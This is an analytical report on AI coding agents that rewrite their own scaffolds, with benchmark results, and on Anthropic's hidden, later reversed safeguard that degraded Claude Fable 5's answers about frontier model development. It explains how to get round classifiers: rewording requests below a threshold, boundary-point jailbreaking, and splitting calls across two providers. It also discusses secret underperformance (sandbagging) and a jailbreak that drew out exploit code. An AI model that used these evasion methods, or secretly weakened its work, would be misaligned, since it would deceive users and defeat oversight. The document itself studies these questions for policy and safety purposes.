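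HGM's developers compared the three methods from the same starting agent, allowing each 800 attempts at benchmark tasks. GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM raised this to 56.7%, the DGM to 53.3% and SICA to 50%, a difference of only two tasks between one method and the next. SICA got stuck less than halfway through. The difference in processor time was clearer, with HGM using 517 hours on SWE-bench and the DGM 1,231. HGM's developers attribute the saving to running edits and tests in parallel, so that a new one can start as soon as another finishes.

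### Open weights and cheaper searches

The same developers ran the Polyglot comparison on Qwen3-Coder models, whose weights are open. HGM improved from 20.3% to 30.5%, close to the DGM's final score with o3-mini and Claude. Open models had become good enough for this kind of search within two years of STOP's failure with Mixtral.

The strongest open-weight result so far came in August 2026. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system, MGM, that rewrote the scaffold around Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and raised the model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. That is above the leaderboard score of GPT-5, which by one estimate has 117 times as many parameters. However, leaderboard scores come from a different scaffold and possibly different rules, so the comparison is better evidence of how much a scaffold can improve a small model than of which model is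 stronger.

MGM gives the agent more information about failures than earlier systems, which showed it the log of one failed task and asked for a fix. MGM can also show it the logs of two failed tasks together. If one task relied on the search tool, the file editor and the test runner, and the other on the test runner, the planner and the memory, the test runner is the most likely cause. Another option is to show a failing agent how an agent from another branch handled the same task, so that it can adapt the useful behavior to its own code without copying the other agent's files. These comparisons use existing logs, so they need no additional tests. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of a scaffold, such edits are more likely to fix a fault, and the benchmark results are consistent with this.

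Others have tried to reduce the testing itself. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, score a proposed edit before running it. They test 96 sample edits, fit a simple formula that predicts success from the parent's score and eight features of the edit, and use it to choose which edits to pursue. Over 12 runs with GPT-4o, the chosen agents averaged 87.0% on 100 unseen problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 84.2% when the formula used only the parent's score. Testing the sample edits takes 6,144 attempts, because each edit needs four passes over 16 problems. The method would save money in a long search, but in a short one the initial testing might well cost more than it saves.

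*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines what can be learned from an agent's modified source code before any benchmark test. It acknowledges that inspecting the code cannot establish how well the agent will perform. Even so, if testing uses most of the API calls, a reliable substitute for some of those tests would let the same search run under a much lower cap on calls.

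Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. It has no separate improvement phase, so the model calls it makes to improve itself are mixed in with those it makes to solve the problem.

### Whether the gains flatten

| Run | Model and access | Calls or cost | Gain | Did it flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | GPT-4, through the API | About 3,000 calls per round | 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, 20.6% to 22.1% on quadratic assignment | Average rose for three rounds, though single runs could fall |
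| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, through APIs | About $7,000 for 15 rounds | 17% to 51% on 50 SWE-bench tasks | Partly; later records came in smaller steps |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, through APIs | About $22,000 for 80 iterations | 20% to 50% | Unsettled after 80 iterations |
| DGM, Polyglot | o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, through APIs | About $5 per 60 tasks tested | 14.2% to 30.7% | Unsettled after 80 iterations |
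| HGM, full SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini, through the API | 8,000 task attempts | 53.2% to 61.4% | Smaller gain from a higher start |
| HGM, Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder, open weights | 800 task attempts | 20.3% to 30.5% | Too short to tell |
| MGM, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, open weights | Edits reuse logs from existing tests | 50.8% to 93.3% | Benchmark nearly exhausted |

None of these runs lasted long enough to estimate the ratio between one round's gain and the next, so they don't show whether the gains have a ceiling. SICA comes closest. Its last three record scores on SWE-bench beat the previous record by 16, 9 and 6 points. The gains appear to be shrinking, but scores on 50 tasks are noisy enough that somewhat different numbers would have been just as likely. Zhang and colleagues left open whether DGM would keep improving in a longer run, but they found that gains tapered off quickly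 when the starting agent made every edit.

HGM's longer run also suggests diminishing returns. HGM gained 16.7 points from 800 attempts on the small SWE-bench set but only 8.2 points from 8,000 attempts on the full set of 500 problems. The longer run started from a higher score and used different tasks, so the whole difference can't be attributed to diminishing returns.

Liu and colleagues' simplified model shows why the shape of a curve can mislead. A scaffold has $L$ parts, $d$ of which are faulty, and each task works only if $k$ particular parts are all sound. The chance of solving a task is then about

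$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k.$$

If a scaffold has 20 parts and each task needs four of them, an agent with ten faulty parts solves about 6% of tasks, and fixing one part adds only three points. With a single faulty part it solves 81%, and fixing that part adds 19 points. The score rises fastest just before it reaches its maximum. In such a system, the search may still have improvements to find after a slow start, and may be nearly finished when the score is rising steeply.

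*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues more generally that an agent whose model never changes must eventually stop improving, since some tasks will be beyond the model however its calls are arranged. In the paper's tests, 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks, and a majority of them failed on 23 of the 55. On a public coding benchmark, the gain from each additional round of revision shrank toward zero, although the remaining tasks were also fewer and harder.

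Bobadilla-Suarez's argument allows for unexpected gains. Returns diminish as long as the set of changes the agent can make stays the same, but a new tool can enlarge that set. For example, an agent that writes itself a debugger can try repairs it couldn't try before. He proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. The DGM gives its agents only part of this freedom, because they cannot change how the archive works or how the system picks a parent. *SIA* describes a system called Hyperagents, in which the rules for how one agent edits another can also be edited, while the model stays fixed.

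High scores on the benchmark used for selection also need some caution. At 93.3%, MGM has only about 15 of Polyglot's 225 tasks left to solve, so the benchmark has little room to show further progress. An agent may also improve at a particular test without improving much at programming. One check is to test the agent on other benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues report gains on some that MGM had not trained its scaffold on. Another is to select on hidden tasks. AIDE², a system included in the survey of related work in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), accepts a rewrite only if it wins on private, held-out tasks.

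### Better scaffolds and better models

All these experiments hold the model fixed, but companies keep improving their models. If next year's model does as well in a plain scaffold as this year's does in an elaborate one, a self-improving agent has put its owner about a year ahead.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues offered an early way to measure the benefit of improvements made to models after training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They estimated how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same benefit, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. It was more than five for most of the improvements they surveyed, and more than 20 for some. They took these figures from published results rather than running their own experiments, and warned that different techniques help on different tasks. They also thought such improvements would be hard to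 govern, because so many people can make them.

The estimate doesn't show whether the successor would benefit from the same scaffold. If it would, the scaffold's owner keeps the advantage when the new model comes out. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the benefit transfers by putting other models into the DGM's starting and final scaffolds, and got opposite results on the two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
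|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude was no better than the old one in the starting scaffold but much better in the final one, so the changes made with the old model helped its successor even more. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold produced a higher score than o3-mini had reached in 80 iterations of self-improvement. With the final scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about three more of the 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support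 that well, but the small gain on Polyglot adds little support.

The difference probably has to do with the tasks. SWE-bench often requires changes to several files in a large project, and a tool that can only overwrite whole files hinders any model. A Polyglot exercise usually means writing one file from scratch, which depends less on the file editor and more on the model's own ability. If so, an agent's improvements to its scaffold last when they remove an obstacle for every model, but soon become redundant when they make up for a particular model's weaknesses.

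A scaffold can even lower a model's scores. Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where it improved very little. On its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, while the complete agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps meant to make the agent reason more carefully interrupted a model that could already reason on its own.

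The gains also depend on the starting point. The DGM's first agent was deliberately crude, and many of its gains came from tools that good commercial agents already have. Its final SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent and fell short of the best closed ones. On a set of about 200 unseen SWE-bench problems, HGM's best agent solved 40.1% with GPT-5 mini, while SWE-agent, a human-written scaffold, solved 39.6% with the same model, a difference of one problem. These systems had mostly caught up with human programmers at building scaffolds, which makes the process cheaper and faster, but they hadn't yet produced a scaffold that a good engineering team couldn't have written.

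MGM is the main evidence against the view that better models gain less from scaffolds. The Qwen model that Liu and colleagues used in 2026 started with a far higher score than the Qwen models in HGM's Polyglot run, and it still gained four times as many points. Better models have less room to improve on a given test, but they also seem to make better edits, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the model already is to solving every task in the test.

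### What restrictions would have done to these runs

A rate limit would have slowed every run that used an API. At 1,000 calls an hour, STOP's 3,000 calls per round would take three hours, which would delay the work but not prevent it. The limit would have slowed the DGM more, because a child agent may need hundreds of calls for a single task and the system tests dozens of children. But Zhang and colleagues had already hit a rate limit and switched to another company's model for part of the work. Only a cap that several providers applied together would have prevented that. A limit would also have given researchers more reason to use methods like HGM's, which allocates its test attempts more carefully, or to predict the value of an edit before running it.

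If API prices had doubled, the DGM's SWE-bench run would have cost $44,000 and SICA's run $14,000. That might well have deterred a university group, but probably not a company. Higher prices would also have made SICA's search favor cheaper scaffolds more strongly, possibly over more capable ones. Under its scoring formula, an agent that costs a dollar more per problem must score five percentage points higher to make up for it. At double the price, the same additional calls would cost two dollars and require ten points. STOP and HGM could have tested fewer candidates in response.

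A provider might instead have banned self-calls, requests in which an agent uses the model to rewrite or test its own scaffold. STOP would have been fairly easy to spot because some of its requests asked GPT-4 to improve a program that itself improved programs by calling a language model. Most of its other requests, however, asked for help with a parity puzzle.

The DGM would have been harder to catch because its calls went to two companies. On SWE-bench, OpenAI received the requests for diagnoses, which were openly about improving a coding agent. Anthropic received the requests for the resulting edits, written as ordinary GitHub issues, along with a very large number of attempts to fix bugs in public software. If OpenAI had refused to provide the diagnoses, Zhang and colleagues could have asked Claude instead. They say nothing fundamental prevents an agent from diagnosing itself.

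A narrower ban that allowed an agent to edit other agents but not itself would have been easy to comply with and less effective. The experiment in which the starting agent made every edit followed that rule and still produced an agent that scored 39% on SWE-bench. A ban broad enough to cover Live-SWE-Agent would have to forbid a coding agent from writing itself a tool during a task.

A provider's rules would have made little difference to HGM's Polyglot run or to MGM. Both used open-weight models, so only the hardware and the cost of running it limited the number of calls. Liu and colleagues also moved the MGM scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, and scored 96.9% on Polyglot without repeating the search.

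## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguard against frontier model development

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public, and restricted its use for building rival models. The 2023 forum post had suggested a similar idea, training GPT-4 to notice when someone was using it for dangerous AI development. But that idea applied to programs that improved the scaffold around a model, whereas Anthropic was concerned about the training of new models. None of Anthropic's examples would cover an agent that rewrites its own prompts and tools.

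### The original safeguard

A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results and the precautions the developer has taken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also covers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was at first available only to vetted partners. Anthropic rewrote the passage on frontier development two days after publishing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum essay from the day after the release, preserves the original.

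In that passage, Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban alone does little to stop a developer willing to break it, whereas the safeguard would act on the requests themselves.

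Anthropic gave three examples of what it intended to limit. The first was pretraining pipelines, which prepare enormous amounts of text and feed it to a new model during the first and largest stage of training. The second was distributed training infrastructure, which splits that work across many chips and keeps it going when some fail. The third was accelerator design, the design of the chips themselves. Few organizations need any of these at the largest scale, and Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

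Fable 5 also had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would get a notice. If a request concerned frontier model development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. The launch announcement listed the areas with visible safeguards but left out frontier model development.

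In the original passage, Anthropic justified the safeguard partly by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Elsewhere in the card, it concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. These claims are compatible, because a model can save engineers a lot of time without being able to do their jobs. Together, they mean that Anthropic was withholding from its rivals a very good assistant that could not yet develop its successor alone.

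### How to weaken an answer without saying so

The card named three possible methods. The simplest is prompt modification, in which the provider changes or adds to the text the model reads. For example, when a classifier flags a request, the provider could add a line to its system message telling the model to keep to textbook material on distributed training. The user would see the reply but not the added line.

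Steering vectors act inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents what it has read so far. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that goes with some trait, for example by averaging the activations for detailed technical answers and subtracting the average for vague ones. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is the direction, the provider can replace $h$ with

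$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

while the model writes its answer. A small $\alpha$ makes the answer slightly vaguer, and a very large one can turn it into nonsense. The weights stay the same, so the next customer's request runs normally.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a common version, the provider adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices:

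$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A provider could train such an add-on to give weaker answers about pretraining and switch it on only for flagged requests.

Weakening a model in one area without damaging it more generally is harder than these descriptions suggest. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what it called apparent distress, which it was tracking as a possible welfare concern. The version it launched produced no more of these signs than the model showed without the safeguard.

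### Backlash and reversal

The safeguard became public within hours, and people who rarely agree about AI policy objected to it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their posts. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" strongly supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, expected the restriction to hamper AI-dependent research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

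The programmer Simon Willison made a narrower complaint in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that conflicted with its maker's goals, and he believed Anthropic had never announced such an intervention before.

The safeguard caused a problem for safety researchers, whose work Anthropic presumably did not want to slow. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in the field could tell, when asked, whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result.

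Anthropic backed down on June 10, one day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It apologized and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

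According to the revised system card of June 11, when a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a code for the category, unless the customer has asked for another model to take over automatically. The revised passage keeps the concern about other developers but leaves out the estimate of 0.03% of traffic.

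### Why a hidden filter can be narrower

Anthropic explained its first choice by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which would let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles frontier development. A rival laboratory's plainly worded request scores 0.9, and a typical university project scores 0.6. If nobody can see the flags, the provider can set the threshold at 0.8 and flag only the rival. If the rival can see them, it can reword its request until it scores 0.7 and is no longer flagged. When the provider lowers the threshold to 0.55 to catch the reworded request, it also flags the university project.

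Attackers already exploit this kind of feedback. The essay on silent safeguards mentions boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters a prompt, using the classifier's results to guide each change. It found prompts that defeated Anthropic's classifiers across many requests. A weakened answer gives the attacker much less information than a notice that a classifier was triggered.

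How much less depends on how far the provider weakens the model. Suppose that a developer suspects silent weakening and tests it by comparing success rates on flagged and unflagged versions of similar tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

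where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. A fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tasks per group to detect. A fall from 80% to 40% takes about 20. A visible notice takes one request. So a provider can hide a mild reduction fairly well, but a mild reduction also leaves the rival with most of the help it wanted.

Two commenters on the essay disagreed about how easily users could detect the weakening. One thought that Chinese laboratories would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals, so only ordinary users would be deceived. The other doubted that someone who had never seen the full model's work on AI research could easily recognize the weakened version. The second commenter is probably right about mild weakening, though a well-funded laboratory could afford to run several hundred test tasks, which an individual researcher usually couldn't.

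The essay also asks why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use them against cyberattacks, where the danger seems more immediate. One possible reason is that many people ask about vulnerabilities in order to fix them. If the model silently held back, a company checking its own software might conclude that it was safe.

### How many of the flags would be right

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, which is a guide to how rarely a typical customer would run into it, but not to how often the classifier would be right when it fired. The following figures are illustrative, apart from the 0.03%.

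Out of 1,000,000 requests, the classifier flags 300. Suppose that 100 of the million really do come from people developing frontier models, and that the classifier catches 80 of those. The share of flags that are right is then

$$\frac{80}{300} \approx 27\%.$$

The other 220 flags are mistakes, and the classifier misses 20 real targets. Those mistakes affect only 0.022% of the 999,900 harmless requests, so Anthropic could truthfully claim very few false positives even though nearly three-quarters of the flags were wrong.

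| Illustrative case | Real targets | Caught | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 80 | 300 | 27% |
| Real targets are ten times rarer | 10 | 8 | 300 | 2.7% |
| Provider widens the filter to resist probing | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Provider makes the classifier more precise | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80% |

The wider filter catches ten more targets but also makes 690 more mistakes. Anthropic expected this kind of tradeoff from making the safeguard visible, and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

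The mistakes would also fall unevenly. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than one organization in a thousand, whereas random mistakes would eventually affect almost every large customer. An agency sending 10,000 ordinary requests, for example, would expect about two. Most mistakes would therefore presumably fall on people whose work resembles frontier development. If all 220 came from a group of academic and safety researchers who sent 2,000 of the million requests, the classifier would wrongly flag 11% of that group's requests, and the 0.03% figure would greatly understate their risk.

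Published figures for a different Anthropic system show why a provider might monitor requests it would not block. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude has written a short safety assessment after its responses across much of its traffic since June 2026. On Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, and the reported false-positive rate is 1%. If that rate applies to harmless conversations, the system would wrongly flag about 10,000 in every million. That may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further, as Anthropic does, but it would be far too many to block.

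### Safety research, trust and correcting mistakes

Much safety research involves training models. Researchers may change a model's pretraining data to see whether the model behaves better, alter its later training, or examine its internal workings. A request to repair a training pipeline looks much the same whether the resulting model is meant to compete with Claude or to test a safety method. Anthropic responded that its classifiers had a narrow target and would affect almost no AI research. Its examples suggest very large projects, and most safety experiments are small. But small experiments often use the same code as large ones, and the single request a classifier examines may not show how many chips will run the result.

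Making the safeguard visible let researchers find out when they had crossed the boundary, though it didn't settle where the boundary should be. One commenter on the essay asked Fable 5 to check and correct some mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and was moved to Opus 4.8. The commenter thought the work was still high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. Checking published mathematics is very different from building a pretraining pipeline, so this looks like a false positive, though a fairly harmless one.

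The harm from such a mistake depends on the task. On the SWE-bench Verified programming test, Anthropic reports 95% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8, so a user sent to Opus 4.8 would often still get a working answer. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test based on real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A mistaken flag would therefore hurt a researcher with a difficult problem much more than one with a routine bug.

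The damage to trust could spread well beyond the flagged requests. Once users knew that Fable 5 might be deliberately giving them worse help, anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had reason to wonder whether it was intentional. The essay compares this with sandbagging, a problem safety researchers study in which a model appears to cooperate but secretly underperforms, though here the company rather than the model would have decided to hold back. The system card treats a misaligned model that undermines research at other AI developers as a risk to assess. With a hidden safeguard in place, an engineer at one of those developers who noticed suspiciously bad work would have had trouble telling whether the company's policy or a fault in the model was the cause.

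In Anthropic's defense, it had disclosed the policy and expected the safeguard to have little effect on anything except frontier development. Providers also do other things that users can't see, such as the safety assessments that Claude writes after conversations, but those don't change the answer. A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may waste days on it or publish a result that depends on it. This seems more objectionable than an open refusal, which at least lets the user try another model.

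Hiding the safeguard also removed the usual way of correcting it, because users can't complain about a flag they never see. Anthropic's earlier filters had often flagged harmless requests, and the essay credits users' complaints with making them more precise. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests itself, but unlike the user, a reviewer who sees only a piece of training code may not know what it is for. The essay also warns that a hidden filter could gradually expand without anyone outside the company noticing. After the reversal, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* listed ways to report a mistaken flag, including a feedback command in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding program) and an appeal form for API requests.

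### Concentrated power and commercial motives

Making the safeguard visible did not address the objection that a small group at Anthropic had decided what everyone else could use the model for, and that the decision protected Anthropic's own lead. The essay calls this pulling up the ladder, because academics, open-source developers and rival companies would find it harder to catch up. Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit Fast.ai proposed that the leading laboratory, rather than everyone else, should give up using its model for frontier work.

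The size of the advantage depends on how much better the restricted model is than the alternatives. Suppose Fable 5 makes AI research 20% faster and Opus 4.8 makes it 10% faster. In a year, a laboratory with Fable 5 does 14.4 months' worth of work at the old pace, while a laboratory limited to Opus 4.8 does 13.2, so the restriction puts the second laboratory 1.2 months behind. If that laboratory is careless, this is the delay Anthropic wanted, but it is also the lead Anthropic's critics feared. Any safeguard of this kind that slows rivals also strengthens the company that imposes it, unless that company slows down too.

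Defenders can reply that outsiders still gained from the release. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a restricted Fable 5 was better for outsiders than none, although it was worse than the unrestricted access researchers were used to. Rivals could also use other companies' models, which makes the concentration of power less serious but weakens the case for the safeguard by the same amount.

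Handing the decision to a neutral third party, as Shevlane had suggested, would address more of the objection. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for laws that would limit recursive self-improvement and give independent evaluators access to AI companies. Such limits would apply to Anthropic as well as its customers.

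Many critics suspected that the real motive was commercial. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier that month, and its system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". The company gave more reasons as the dispute went on. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited its terms of service and national security. The company said it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips and erode the lead of the United States and its allies.

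A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that the policy may have been more about competition than safety. The review still considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, as long as it does so openly. It criticizes only the hidden version of the policy, which it calls a serious mistake.

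The design of the safeguard fits the commercial explanation somewhat better than the safety one. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, but its classifiers filter requests by topic, not by how careful the sender is, so they would block a rival with excellent safeguards along with a reckless one. Anthropic could answer that it can't reliably inspect every rival, and that a careless developer would claim to be careful. But it already vets customers for Mythos 5, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 runs without these classifiers, so exceptions for trusted organizations were possible.

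### What became of the safeguard

Anthropic kept the restriction and seems to have extended it to other models. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, still listed a refusal category called "frontier_llm" for requests that could help develop competing AI models. The description had hardly changed since the June version. Both versions warn that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this category, and neither mentions the danger of speeding up AI development.

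The system cards give less detail. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, names biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still refers to classifiers for frontier model development, as does its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

Extending the safeguard to Opus 5 would be consistent with its original purpose. Opus 5 was released on July 24, and its abilities in AI research are comparable to those of Mythos 5, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic had restricted only Fable 5, a rival could have switched to Opus 5 and lost little. The government's suspension of Fable 5 was a different kind of measure because it limited who could use the model.

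Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for refusals in the frontier-development category even when the model has produced no output. Refusals over cybersecurity are free at that stage. Anthropic says charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but researchers whose requests are wrongly refused also have to pay. The company says it bills only in categories where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. That would be an improvement on the launch, but a low volume of false positives can still be a large share of the flags, as in the example above.

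A single flag can also affect more than one request. If a customer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. This saves the customer from paying for repeated refusals, but one mistaken flag can leave a long coding session with the weaker model.

Anthropic now tells the customer's program when the safeguard has acted, but the person relying on the answer may not find out, because the programmer decides whether to tell them. The API delivers a refusal as a normal response with a code in it, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. An agent may also call other agents, each of which can receive its own refusals, and according to the guide, programmers need to set up fallback for those calls separately.

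## Limits on who may use a model, and the open-weight alternative

The safeguard on Fable 5 filtered requests by topic, so the same customer could get help with a website but be refused help with a pretraining pipeline. A provider can also restrict who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both restrictions were about cyberattacks, but they are relevant to self-improvement because they show how fast a provider can cut off access and how well it can choose whom to cut off.

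### Release to chosen partners

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but limited it to selected partners in a defensive cybersecurity program. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

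Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners whose software or systems many people depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organizations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that about 150 more would join.

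The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it didn't know what people would do with it. Anthropic had a stronger case for waiting, because it was concerned about a specific use and had evidence that the model was good at it. Willison, who later objected to the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

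With so few users, Anthropic knew who every partner was and didn't have to guess from a request whether the sender was an attacker. But the restriction kept everyone else, including the many small software makers who also had flaws to fix, from using the model for any purpose. The general public got a model of this class on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). By then Anthropic had classifiers to block cyberattacks and could sell Fable 5 to customers it didn't know.

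The partner program did nothing to slow AI development inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and running agents. All three can contribute to building the next model.

### The order of June 12

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order explicitly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not cover citizens or lawful permanent residents.

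Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that it did so "within hours" of the letter. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the concern, and it had to work out for itself that a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) had prompted the order.

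Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side, saying that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

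Anthropic later published test results that support its account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A government could reasonably worry that a technique that had exposed minor flaws would expose worse ones with more effort, but the officials did not publish evidence that it had.

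Lutnick based the order on cybersecurity alone, not self-improvement. Two days earlier, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of four kinds of risk, listing automated research and development separately from cybersecurity. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an alarmed opinion piece about self-improvement, also treats the order separately from Anthropic's warnings about AI building itself. The order did not prevent American employees from using the models to develop their successors.

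### Whether a reply from a model is an export

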